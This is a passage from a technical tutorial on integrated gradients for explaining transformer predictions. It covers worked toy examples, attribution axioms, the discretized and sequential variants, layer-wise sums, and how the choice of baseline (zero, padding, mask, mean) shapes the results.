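Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. F must be continuous and have gradients almost everywhere for this argument to hold, so isolated kinks like the one in the example above don't invalidate it.

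The attributions therefore divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline were an empty record with a logit of −2 in the asthma model, the attributions for the 40-year-old patient, whose logit is 0.41, would sum to 2.41. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself.

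### [superb, great] from a zero baseline

The four-word model is small enough to integrate exactly. Suppose that the baseline replaces both embeddings with zeros. At the point α along the path, "superb" has a selection score of −2α and a value score of 2α, and "great" has 2α and α. The selection scores differ by 4α, so the attention on "great" is

a(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4α))

and "superb" gets 1 − a(α). The two words start with half the attention each, and "great" ends with 0.982.

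The gradient on a word's value coordinate is that word's attention weight. The average of a(α) along the path is (ln(1 + e⁴) − ln 2) / 4 = 0.831. The value coordinate of "great" changes by 1 along the path, so its attribution is 1 × 0.831 = 0.831. The value coordinate of "superb" changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.831) = 0.337.

The gradient on a selection coordinate, attention weight × (value score − output), comes to −α × a(α) × (1 − a(α)) for "great" and the same expression with a plus sign for "superb". Integration by parts gives

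∫₀¹ α × a(α) × (1 − a(α)) dα = (0.982 − 0.831) / 4 = 0.0377

The selection score of "great" rises by 2 along the path, so its attribution is 2 × (−0.0377) = −0.075. The score of "superb" falls by 2, so its attribution is −2 × 0.0377 = −0.075.

| Token occurrence | Selection coordinate | Value coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | −0.075 | 0.831 | 0.756 |
| superb | −0.075 | 0.337 | 0.262 |
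| Both | −0.151 | 1.169 | 1.018 |

The total matches the model's output of 1.018, since the output at the baseline is 0. "Great" gets a larger attribution than "superb", even though its value score is half as large, because it receives nearly five times as much attention on average over the path. Both selection coordinates are negative because both movements shift attention from the higher-value word to the lower-value one.

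"Superb" gets 0.262 from integrated gradients, compared with 0.0006 from the gradient at the end of the path. Most of the difference comes from the early part of the path, where attention is still spread fairly evenly across the words.

### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing axioms, or properties that any attribution method ought to have. They had found that when a test on altered inputs gave a bad result, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the attribution method, the model, or the oddness of the altered inputs. They use five axioms besides completeness.

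| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one coordinate and give different outputs, that coordinate gets a non-zero attribution. |
| Dummy | A coordinate that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
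| Symmetry | Two interchangeable coordinates get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. |

Gradient times input fails the sensitivity axiom in the one-variable example. IG satisfies it because of completeness: if the input and baseline differ in only one coordinate, that coordinate's attribution equals the whole change in output. IG is also linear, so for a classifier with two logits, the attributions for the difference between the logits are the attributions for one minus those for the other.

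Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail implementation invariance because they pass scores backwards through the layers by rules that depend on how the network is built. SHAP and SmoothGrad satisfy this axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), so the axiom alone does not single out integrated gradients.

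The axioms together don't make IG the only choice either. Any path from baseline to input gives a method with completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property, as long as no coordinate reverses direction along the way. Among single paths, only the straight line also preserves symmetry. An average over many paths can preserve it too, as the Shapley–Shubik method from economics does. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller coordinate all along the line. Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each coordinate. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

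Implementation invariance also covers less than its name suggests. It compares networks as functions of embeddings, but a user sees only tokens and predictions. Suppose we add 10 to every selection score in the four-word vocabulary. Every output stays the same, but IG from the zero vector now gives "great" 0.379 and "superb" 0.639, which reverses their order. Along the path from zero, the selection coordinate of "great" now rises by 12 instead of 2, and that of "superb" rises by 8 instead of falling by 2. The attributions sum to 1.018 both before and after the change, and both sets satisfy the axioms.

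### Applying IG to a real transformer

IG looks up the tokens' embeddings and interpolates between those vectors, because the formula doesn't work on token numbers. The documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, gives the example of a vocabulary in which type 2 diabetes is entry 245 and the padding token, which fills unused positions, is entry 0. A path between the two numbers passes through 61.25, but the embedding table has no such row. Rounding wouldn't help, because the order of a vocabulary is arbitrary and row 61 could hold any code.

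Anything that is the same in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the two. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* uses this to keep BERT's special tokens out of the results. Its baseline replaces a review's words with padding but keeps the classification token. For a laboratory result in BERT-LER, the analyst must decide whether the baseline changes only the test's embedding or also the embedding for its percentile band. If it changes both, the attribution covers the test and its result together.

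The next choice is which output to explain. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* uses logits by default and offers probabilities and log probabilities as alternatives, while Seldon uses the probability. In [superb, great], the probability of a positive review rises from 0.5 at the zero baseline to 0.735. IG on the probability attributes 0.171 to "great" and 0.064 to "superb", so "great" gets 73% of the total, compared with 74% for IG on the logit. The shares differ because the probability's gradient is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), so IG on the probability gives less weight to the parts of the path where p is near 0 or 1. The effect can be much larger when the logits are larger.

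No one can integrate a 12-layer transformer by hand, so software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × sum for k = 1 to m of ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two differ too much. The function described in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* can return this difference, the completeness error, along with the attributions. It uses 50 points by default and places and weights them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which is very accurate for smooth functions.

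A small completeness error doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate. With m = 4, the formula gives 0.810 for "great" and 0.150 for "superb". The sum of 0.960 is only 6% too low, but the attribution for "superb" is 43% too low, and the excess on "great" partly offsets this in the sum. Taking the four gradients at the midpoints of the steps instead of their ends gives 0.757 and 0.256, with no extra computation.

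Layer normalisation can cause a much larger error. If a network normalises the vector that the path scales up from zero, the result is the same at every point except extremely close to the baseline, where the whole change takes place. Evenly spaced points would miss this change and give attributions that are all near zero, which the completeness check would catch.

Once the error is down to a few per cent, extra points seem to improve the attributions little. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) explained the predictions of DistilBERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Raising m from 30 to 300 cut the average completeness error from 3.4% to 0.7%. They also measured log-odds, the change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the 20% of words with the highest attributions. A more negative number means the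 masked words mattered more. The log-odds went from −0.950 to −0.940, which is slightly worse.

### From a vector to one number

Integrated gradients on BERT's embeddings give each token occurrence 768 attributions, one per coordinate. Seldon adds these up to get one score per token. This preserves completeness, because the token scores have the same total as the coordinate attributions. The sum also keeps the sign. In [film, awful], "awful" gets −0.881, which equals the model's entire output.

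Some analysts use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, instead of the signed sum. The norm for "awful" is 0.735, the same as for "great" in [film, great], so it can't show which way a word pushed the prediction. In [superb, great], the norms are 0.835 for "great" and 0.346 for "superb", and their total of 1.18 doesn't correspond to any quantity in the model. Only the signed sum is suitable for dividing a prediction among tokens. The norm is useful only when a token's coordinates have large attributions that cancel. The sum is then near zero but the norm isn't, so the analyst can tell that the small sum results from opposing effects.

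Later processing can undo completeness again. A word or drug name may consist of several tokens, and Interpreto averages their scores by default, although it can also sum them. In a BERT example, Potts subtracts the sentence's mean score from each token's score and divides by the norm of the scores before colouring the words. For [superb, great], this would give "great" a score of +0.31 and "superb" a score of −0.31. A reader would think "superb" was a negative word, although its original score was only below the sentence's average.

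### What the attributions do not measure

A word's attribution can differ from the effect of deleting it. "Great" has an attribution of 0.756, but deleting it leaves the one-word review [superb] and raises the output from 1.018 to 2. The baseline vector for "great" still occupies a position and takes a share of the attention, whereas after deletion "superb" gets all of it. Similarly, "film" has an attribution of exactly zero in [film, great] because its embedding equals the baseline, but deleting it raises the output from 0.881 to 1.

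The two measures also differ when evidence is redundant. A lecture from UT Austin uses a prediction of the form "A or B". When both features are present, changing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient assigns no importance to either. We can write this as F = min(1, A + B), with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output then grows over the first half of the path and stays flat over the second, and IG gives each feature 0.5. This is a sensible way to split credit between two features that are each sufficient, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one.

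Attributions also describe the model rather than the world. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. IG showed that the network correctly used "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, a chance pattern it had picked up from its training data. With medical records, it is easy to mistake an attribution for a causal effect. If prednisone had a large positive attribution in the asthma model, the likely reason would be that doctors prescribe it to patients whose asthma is already severe. Stopping the drug could harm the patient, even if removing its code from the record lowered the predicted risk.

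Attribution has a limited role even within the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes treat causal validation as a separate task from attribution, and recommend analysing the network's internal circuits to learn how it processed the inputs.

### Paths that stay near real words

Halfway from zero to [superb, great], the embeddings are (−1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and no word in the vocabulary has either embedding. This hardly matters in the four-word model, because we know the formula at every point. But a trained transformer has only received rows of its embedding table, so nothing in training controlled how it behaves between those rows. If its gradients there are erratic, IG still adds them up, and completeness still holds.

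Sanyal and Ren respond with discretized integrated gradients (DIG), which bends the path towards real words. The algorithm starts at the input word and looks through its nearest neighbours in the embedding table for an anchor word. Each coordinate of the anchor should lie between the current word's coordinate and the baseline's. Where one doesn't, the algorithm replaces it with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the current word's. The greedy version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. DIG then multiplies each gradient by the length of the step to the next point and adds up the products:

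DIG_i(x) ≈ sum over k of ∂F(x^k) / ∂x_i × (x_i^(k+1) − x_i^k)

DIG is a path method, so it keeps completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property. It does not preserve symmetry, because the straight line is the only single path that does. The search takes time proportional to the number of words times the number of points times the number of neighbours. It has to find the points one after another, whereas IG can process all its points at once.

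Numerical error is also harder to reduce in DIG than in IG. Adding points in IG samples the same line more densely, whereas in DIG it adds anchor words and makes the path longer and more winding. Sanyal and Ren measured the average completeness error for DistilBERT on SST2.

| Number of points | IG error | DIG error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

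The solution is to fix the path first and then insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds of insertion reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, although the log-odds score worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

On DistilBERT and SST2, DIG cut the average distance between a path point and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.227. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, DIG also beat IG on tests that remove or keep the top-ranked words. The evidence that nearness to words caused the improvement is weaker. Choosing the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary improved the log-odds score on IMDb reviews from −0.446 to −0.834, and the best version of DIG reached only −0.878. The correlation between log-odds and distance from real words ranged from 1.00 to −0.68 across the nine combinations, and each correlation was calculated from just three methods.

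A later comparison mostly reversed the result. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the tests on the same three models and three datasets but replaced the padding baseline with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. By my count of his published scores, plain IG won 26 of 27 comparisons.

 The choice of baseline apparently mattered more than the shape of the path.

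*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another non-linear path past real words and reports better scores than existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) keeps the straight line for health records but starts it from the mean embedding, so that its points stay closer to typical sequences. It also replaces even spacing with a schedule α = t^θ and chooses θ separately for each input, so that few tokens get large attributions. An exact line integral doesn't depend on how fast a point moves along the line, so if the method weights each gradient by the length of its step, θ can change only the approximation error.

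### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard instead objects that moving all the words at once can produce a sentence with a different meaning, even if every point on the path lies near a real word. Sanyal and Ren had also noted that their method doesn't strictly enforce the meaning of the altered sentence. For each word, Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients (SIG) moves only that word in a straight line from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

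Completeness now holds for each word separately. The attributions of word i's coordinates sum to

F(sentence) − F(sentence with word i masked)

but the word totals needn't add up to the difference between the sentence and a fully masked one. On BERT and SST2, with 50 points, the sum missed that difference by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG. SIG keeps implementation invariance, but it preserves symmetry only among the coordinates of a single word.

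With a zero baseline instead of the mask, SIG gives "great" 1.018 − 0.238 = 0.780 and "superb" 1.018 − 0.881 = 0.137 in [superb, great]. These add up to 0.917, which is 0.101 short of the output. In the "A or B" example, SIG has the same failure that IG corrected. It gives both features zero, because replacing either one alone doesn't change the output.

SIG takes longer than IG by a factor equal to the number of words, about 25 for a sentence in SST2. Explaining 2,000 IMDb reviews for BERT took around five days on one graphics processor. Enguehard suggests using fewer points, and SIG with 10 points beat IG with 250 in about the same time. The equation above allows a much bigger speedup, because a word's total is the difference between two outputs. Running the network once on the full sentence and once with each word masked gives the exact totals without gradients. The path affects only how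 a word's total is divided among its coordinates, and the word score adds those shares back together.

SIG's word scores are therefore the effects of masking single words, rescaled without changing their order. SIG beat IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons, which Enguehard takes as evidence that preserving the sentence's meaning leads to better explanations. A simpler explanation is that the comparisons also involve masking words and measuring the change in the prediction, which favours SIG because it ranks words in almost the same way.

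### Exact sums across layers

The proof of completeness works for any sequence of vectors, including those inside a network. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses it to divide a language model's prediction among its layers instead of its input tokens. The method joins the vectors at one position after successive layers into a path, starting from the average vector over the sequence as a baseline. At each point on the path, it computes the probability of the predicted token by applying only the model's final normalisation, output matrix and softmax.

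The value for each segment of the path is the probability at its end minus the probability at its start. When we add these values, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving exactly the final probability minus the baseline probability. Nguyen's default method computes these differences without gradients, so the number of points doesn't affect the total, and the only error is rounding.

In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the token "capital" in its answer, the segment ending at layer 12 receives 0.959 of the probability. Layer 14 receives −0.081, so the token was less readable after that layer than before it. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", the last layer alone receives 0.59.

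The scores are exact, but Nguyen acknowledges that they leave out part of a layer's effect. A layer also affects the prediction by supplying information to the layers above it, and IG-Lens misses this because it sends each vector straight to the output. The scores also depend on which layers the analyst includes, since each segment includes the effects of any layers it skips. IG-Lens therefore locates the depth at which a prediction becomes readable, which may not be the layer the prediction depends on most. Nguyen proposes to test how the two are connected by disabling layers and measuring the drop in probability, but has not yet published results.

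## How the choice of baseline changes the result

The choice of baseline affects both the total that integrated gradients divides among the inputs and each input's share of it. It can even reverse a comparison between methods, as apparently happened when Enguehard retested discretized integrated gradients.

The difficulty is that a vocabulary has no obvious entry for "nothing". Analysts use several substitutes.

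| Baseline | What replaces each token | What the attributions explain | Did training include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The difference from the output for blank vectors | Usually not |
| Padding | The token that fills unused positions | The difference from the output for an empty sequence | Yes, but usually hidden from attention |
| Mask | The placeholder for a hidden word | The difference from the output for a text with every word hidden | In BERT, only a few masks at a time |
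| Unknown token | The entry for items outside the vocabulary | The difference from the output for a sequence of unrecognised items | Only if the training data had such items |
| Mean embedding | The average of many embeddings | The difference from the output for a sequence of average tokens | No |
| Many real sequences | Other sequences from the data, one at a time | The difference from the average output for those sequences | Yes, if the analyst leaves them intact |

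### What each baseline stands for

Du and colleagues use a baseline of zeros for their asthma model and describe it as an "uninformative" input state, but nothing in training makes it uninformative. The network still adds its biases and position information to a zero vector and computes a prediction, which could be high or low. The only way to find out which is to run the model on the baseline.

The case for a padding baseline is that the model learns during training that padding carries no information. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that this happens because padding appears in inputs regardless of their content or label. But the model can learn this only if it can attend to padding during training. Most implementations prevent that with an attention mask, a list of positions to ignore, which gives padding a weight of zero. The model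 then learns nothing about the padding embedding, so a baseline that puts this embedding at unmasked positions gives the model a vector it was not trained to handle. Some software also fixes the padding embedding at zero, which makes the padding and zero baselines identical.

An analyst must also decide which parts of the input the baseline keeps unchanged. *BiPETE* replaces every code in a patient's record with padding but keeps the original visit and days-ago embeddings. Integrated gradients then compares each code with a blank event that has the same timing, and assigns no attribution to the timing itself.

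The model learns a meaning for the mask token that is closer to "some word belongs here" than to "nothing". BERT's pretraining places masks among real words, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled reviews uses no masks, so a review made entirely of masks is unlike anything the model was trained on. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers a mask token to zero or mean vectors because those vectors can feed the model artificial signals. The same objection applies to a mask token in any model that wasn't trained with one.

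The unknown token is a less common baseline. A text model that splits words into fragments can represent almost any string, so the unknown token hardly ever occurs and its embedding may be poorly trained. In hospital data the token could be common, for instance if a model uses it for all codes below some frequency. The baseline would then mean "an event too rare to have its own code", which a model might reasonably associate with serious illness.

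"Mean embedding" can refer to two vectors. The vocabulary mean weights every row of the embedding table equally. The usage mean weights each embedding by how often its token appears in the data, so common tokens dominate it. In a vocabulary of 153,000 medical codes, most of them rare, the two means could be far apart.

The last option is to use many baselines. Expected Gradients runs IG from a sample of real inputs and averages the attributions, which then sum to the output minus the average output for the baselines. *XU-RS* does this for medical exam questions, using prompts from the training split as baselines. Each baseline has to match the explained prompt position by position, so the method cuts the end off long ones and pads short ones. It also keeps the explained prompt's attention mask and positions, so the model can attend to padding in a short baseline. These changes can make the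 baselines unlike the model's training data, even though they come from real prompts.

### [film, great] from several baselines

The four-word model allows an exact comparison. Suppose that the baseline puts the same vector at both positions, with selection score s and value score v. At the point α along the path, the words have these scores:

film: selection s(1 − α), value v(1 − α)

great: selection s(1 − α) + 2α, value v(1 − α) + α

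The selection scores differ by 2α whatever s is, so the attention on "great" follows the same curve from every such baseline:

a(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2α))

It rises from 0.5 to 0.881, with an average of 0.717. "Film" gets the remaining attention, 0.283 on average. These averages are the average gradients on the two value coordinates. On the selection coordinates, the gradient is α × a(α) × (1 − a(α)) for "great" and the negative of that for "film", with an average size of 0.082. Multiplying each average gradient by the distance that its coordinate moves gives

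IG of film = 0.082s − 0.283v

IG of great = 0.881 − 0.082s − 0.717v

The two add up to 0.881 − v, which is the output for the review minus the output for the baseline.

With a baseline of zero, "film" gets an attribution of 0 and "great" gets 0.881. If the baseline is instead the mean embedding of the four vocabulary words, (0.5, 0.5), "film" gets −0.101 and "great" gets 0.481.

"Film" gets a negative attribution from the mean baseline because the average word in this vocabulary is positive. Along the path, the value score at the first position falls from 0.5 to 0 while that position holds 28% of the attention on average, which lowers the review's score by 0.142. The selection score there also falls by 0.5, which shifts some attention to "great" and raises the score by 0.041. The resulting attribution of −0.101 correctly describes how "film" makes this review's score differ from that of two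 average words, but it doesn't mean that "film" makes reviews negative.

The result changes again when the baseline is the usage mean, the average embedding over all the tokens in the training data. In the six training reviews from the signed-frequency example, "film" makes up half of the 12 tokens, "awful" a quarter, "great" a sixth and "superb" a twelfth, so the usage mean is (0.667, 0.083). With this baseline, "film" gets an attribution of +0.031.

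| Baseline | Output for baseline | film | great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Vocabulary mean | 0.5 | −0.101 | 0.481 |
| Usage mean | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.766 |
| "great" at both positions | 1 | −0.119 | 0 |
| "awful" at both positions | −1 | 0.447 | 1.434 |
| "superb" at both positions | 2 | −0.730 | −0.389 |
| All 16 two-word sequences, averaged | 0.164 | 0.048 | 0.669 |

The last row is Expected Gradients with every ordered pair of words as a reference. Its result differs from that of the vocabulary mean, although both treat the four words equally, because most real sequences mix words and attention then matters. The two would match if every reference repeated a single word, since both formulas are linear in s and v. "Superb" contributes its full value of 2 to the vocabulary mean, but in a real sequence the other word usually gets most of the attention. The average output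 over the references is therefore only 0.164, compared with 0.5 for the mean embedding, and "film" comes out slightly positive.

### A token equal to the baseline gets zero

When the baseline is "great", the word "great" gets an attribution of exactly 0 because its embedding doesn't change along the path, even though the word accounts for the model's entire output for the review. "Film" gets 0 in the first row of the table for the same reason, but that result happens to look sensible because "film" has a value of zero.

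Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any token that matches the baseline at its position. With a mask, padding or unknown-token baseline, this applies to every real occurrence of that token. An unknown code in a patient's record, for example, gets zero attribution from an unknown-token baseline even if it strongly affects the prediction. Averaging over baselines drawn from real sequences reduces the problem, because a token then gets zero only from the baselines that have the same token at the same position.

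Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, applied IG to single layers of BERT to measure how much each token contributes to the updated vector of a target token. One of their baselines for the attention step sets every position to the target token's own vector. IG gives zero attribution to an input that equals its baseline, so the target's contribution to itself is always zero. They estimated the missing term separately, either from its share under a zero baseline or from its attention weight, and then rescaled everything to restore completeness. This baseline was still among the best at making the attributions for a layer's two components combine into the attributions for the whole layer. On that test, the choice of baseline mattered far more for attention than for the feed-forward network. The test measures internal consistency, so it doesn't show which baseline best identifies the tokens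 that the model relies on.

### Layer normalisation near a zero baseline

A zero baseline can also cause a numerical problem that has nothing to do with its meaning. Take an embedding e whose entries have mean m and standard deviation σ, and suppose that the network normalises it before doing anything else. At the point α on a path from zero, the vector is αe, with mean αm and standard deviation ασ. Leaving out the learned vectors γ and β, normalisation gives

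(αe − αm) / (ασ) = (e − m) / σ

The α cancels, so the rest of the network receives the same vector at every point except α = 0, where the formula divides zero by zero.

Real implementations avoid that division by adding a small constant ε to the variance. As *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves, the result then depends slightly on scale. The normalised vector is (e − m)/σ multiplied by

r(α) = ασ / √(α²σ² + ε)

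With σ = 1 and that paper's ε of 10⁻⁶, r is 0.707 at α = 0.001 and 0.995 at α = 0.01, so nearly all the change in r happens in the first hundredth of the path.

Suppose that the rest of the network is linear in the normalised vector and that the token's true attribution is 1. An average over 50 evenly spaced points, starting at α = 0.02, gives 0.003, and 1,000 points give only 0.51. The 50 Gauss–Legendre points that Captum uses by default give 1.08, which is more accurate because the points are denser near the ends of the path. But with the ε of 10⁻¹² that some implementations use, they also give almost 0.

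*LibraGrad* (2024) proves the general result that, for layer normalisation with a zero baseline and a fixed number of evenly spaced steps, the computed IG tends to zero as ε does. As ε shrinks, the scale of the input has less effect on the output of layer normalisation, so the slope in the direction of the input approaches zero. Every sample on the path measures the slope in that direction, so every sample's contribution approaches zero too.

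This applies to a token's signed sum over its coordinates, and the individual coordinates can still be large. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows why. If scaling the input doesn't change a function's output, the gradient at α is 1/α times the gradient at the full input. With 50 evenly spaced points, the first five therefore supply just over half of each coordinate's attribution. The large positive and negative attributions cancel in the signed sum but not in the L2 norm, so a score based on the L2 norm depends mostly on inputs that are close to blank.

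That may partly explain a poor result in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which applied IG from a zero baseline to a large language model and scored each token by the norm. Early tokens scored far too high, and the decisive word, "Columbia", was hard to pick out. The paper attributes this to the low-α part of the path, where the inputs are unlike anything in training and the gradients are large. It concludes that IG performs poorly for such models, but the example combines a zero baseline with a norm, so this result is weaker evidence against IG with another baseline and a signed sum.

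### How position embeddings change this

BERT adds a position embedding p to the token embedding before it normalises. If the path scales only the token embedding, the vector at α is αe + p, which doesn't shrink to zero. Let q be the standard deviation of p, and assume that e and p are uncorrelated. The token's share of the normalised vector is then scaled by

r(α) = ασ / √(α²σ² + q² + ε)

The q² term acts like ε but is much larger, so the change spreads out along the path. If q equals σ, the factor rises gradually from 0 to 0.707, and 50 evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.701. When q is a tenth of σ, the estimate from 50 points is 0.895, while the true value is 0.995. A small position embedding therefore only partly solves the problem.

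*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* found a similar effect in networks that apply the same block repeatedly. When the experimenters shrank the network's state but left an added input vector at its natural size, the spread of the sum stayed above about 0.8 and the block's sensitivity to small changes levelled off near 4 instead of growing without limit.

The protection against shrinking disappears if the software scales the sum of the two embeddings. It also depends on the model's design, because a model like BERT-LER, which puts time into the attention step instead of the embedding, may have no vector added to a diagnosis code.

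A baseline of padding, mask or mean embeddings usually avoids the problem because the path doesn't approach a zero vector. The problem depends on the spread of a vector's entries, not their size. A vector with 100 in every position is long but has no spread, so it causes the same problem in normalisation as a zero vector.

### Evidence from agency scores

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison for a text transformer in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They studied BERTAgent, a model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. BERTAgent builds on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that also learned by filling in masked words. Their samples were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDb reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and 300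 very short tweets.

The comparison used zero, mask, padding and mean baselines, with 300 steps each. All four kept the special tokens at the start and end of the text. For each baseline, the words were ranked by the absolute size of their attributions, and each ranking was scored on two metrics. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it changes when only those words are kept, and lower is better.

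The choice of baseline made little difference. The curves for the zero, padding and mean baselines were practically the same on all four datasets. The mask baseline was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness, and on sufficiency when only a small share of the words was kept. Its gap from the others was small but statistically significant.

Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline partly because they wanted a baseline with an output close to zero. Its output was the closest to zero at all text lengths except in a narrow range between 10 and 20 tokens. The outputs for the padding and mean baselines varied with text length, so an analyst who used either would measure short and long texts from different starting points.

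The mask baseline did best on one measure, the completeness error, with zero slightly behind and padding and mean last. Evidently, a baseline can make the integral easy to compute without improving the ranking. The error is also divided by the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so a baseline whose output is close to the input's can look worse just because the denominator is small.

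Increasing the number of steps beyond 50 had almost no effect on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps, the number they adopted. This agrees with Sanyal and Ren's finding that extra steps improve the sum of the attributions more than their ranking.

Three psychologists then judged IG's output on 200 texts. In 22 of these, at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent had the sign of the agency wrong, so those texts were dropped. In the other 178, the psychologists found that IG picked out most of the agentic wording, with false alarms in about 20% of texts. They saw only the zero-baseline version, so we can't tell from their ratings which baseline is best.

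### Sequential IG from a zero baseline

Aghababaei and colleagues also tested Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding. They used a zero baseline, with 300 steps on the short tweets and 50 on the other datasets to save time. The method beat plain IG only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for IG, and they judged that the results didn't justify the extra time.

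In Enguehard's own tests, the sequential method did better in most comparisons. The baseline is a more likely reason for the difference than the smaller number of steps, because plain IG's rankings barely changed above 50 steps. Enguehard used the same mask token as the baseline and to hide words in the tests. With a zero baseline, the two no longer match, and most of the advantage disappears. This suggests that the earlier results came largely from matching the baseline to the test, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

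### Evidence from health records

Amirahmadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the mean. They explained transformers that predict new cases of heart failure in the hospital database MIMIC-IV and early death in a second dataset, MDC. Using the mean input embedding as the baseline gave higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency on both datasets.

One study used a usage mean, computed over the inputs in a validation set. Aghababaei and colleagues describe their baseline as the mean of the whole set of RoBERTa's input embeddings, which sounds like a vocabulary mean. The two studies may therefore have tested different baselines under the same name.

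The improvement doesn't seem to come from the other part of the method, which changes the spacing of points along the path. That change made the attributions 9% to 18% more concentrated on a few tokens, by the paper's sparsity measure, but hardly affected comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

### A model that trains on its baseline

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the mask token as the baseline because of how its model, Steerling-8B, was trained. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after random masking. For each block of text, training picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model therefore sees blocks with anywhere from a few tokens masked to almost all of them, and the mask embedding comes to represent "no information at this position".

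Under a general condition called validity, an attribution may refer to an altered input only if training covered that kind of alteration. Zero and padding vectors fail this condition in an ordinary autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it and has not been trained to represent a missing token.

The argument is strong for the masked end of the path and weaker for the points in between. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as a series of states that the model was trained on, but training included only masks and real tokens. Steerling, like any other model, was not trained on a vector halfway between the mask and "great", so a well-trained baseline doesn't guarantee reliable gradients along the path.

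They define a token's importance as the drop in the logit when the mask replaces that token. As with sequential IG, running the model twice gives this drop, with no need to integrate along a path. Here, both runs use the kinds of input the model was trained on.

### A contrast from images

The choice of baseline can matter much more in other domains. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, is the difference between the scores from adding and from removing pixels in order of attribution, and higher is better. IG scored 0.156 from a black image, 0.272 from an image of the average colour and 0.304, almost twice the lowest score, from a blurred copy of the photograph.

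Part of the reason may be that real images contain black pixels, whereas few words have an embedding near zero. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even the pixels of a black dog. A blurred copy of an image also has no obvious equivalent in text.

The path from baseline to input also mattered. Kim and colleagues' method introduces the main structures of an image before the fine detail, and its scores varied by only 0.032 across the same three baselines. But on text, with the same settings, it did worse than plain IG in three of four tests. An advantage on images evidently doesn't always carry over to tokens, and the size of the baseline effect may not either.

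### How training could explain the conflict

The mask token's usefulness as a baseline may depend on how the model was trained, which would explain the results for it. Steerling was trained on heavily masked text throughout its pretraining. BERTAgent's parent model was pretrained on text with scattered masks, and BERTAgent was then trained to score agency from complete texts. BERTAgent may therefore represent a row of masks as some typical sentence rather than as missing content. The attributions would then describe the difference from that sentence, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing words.

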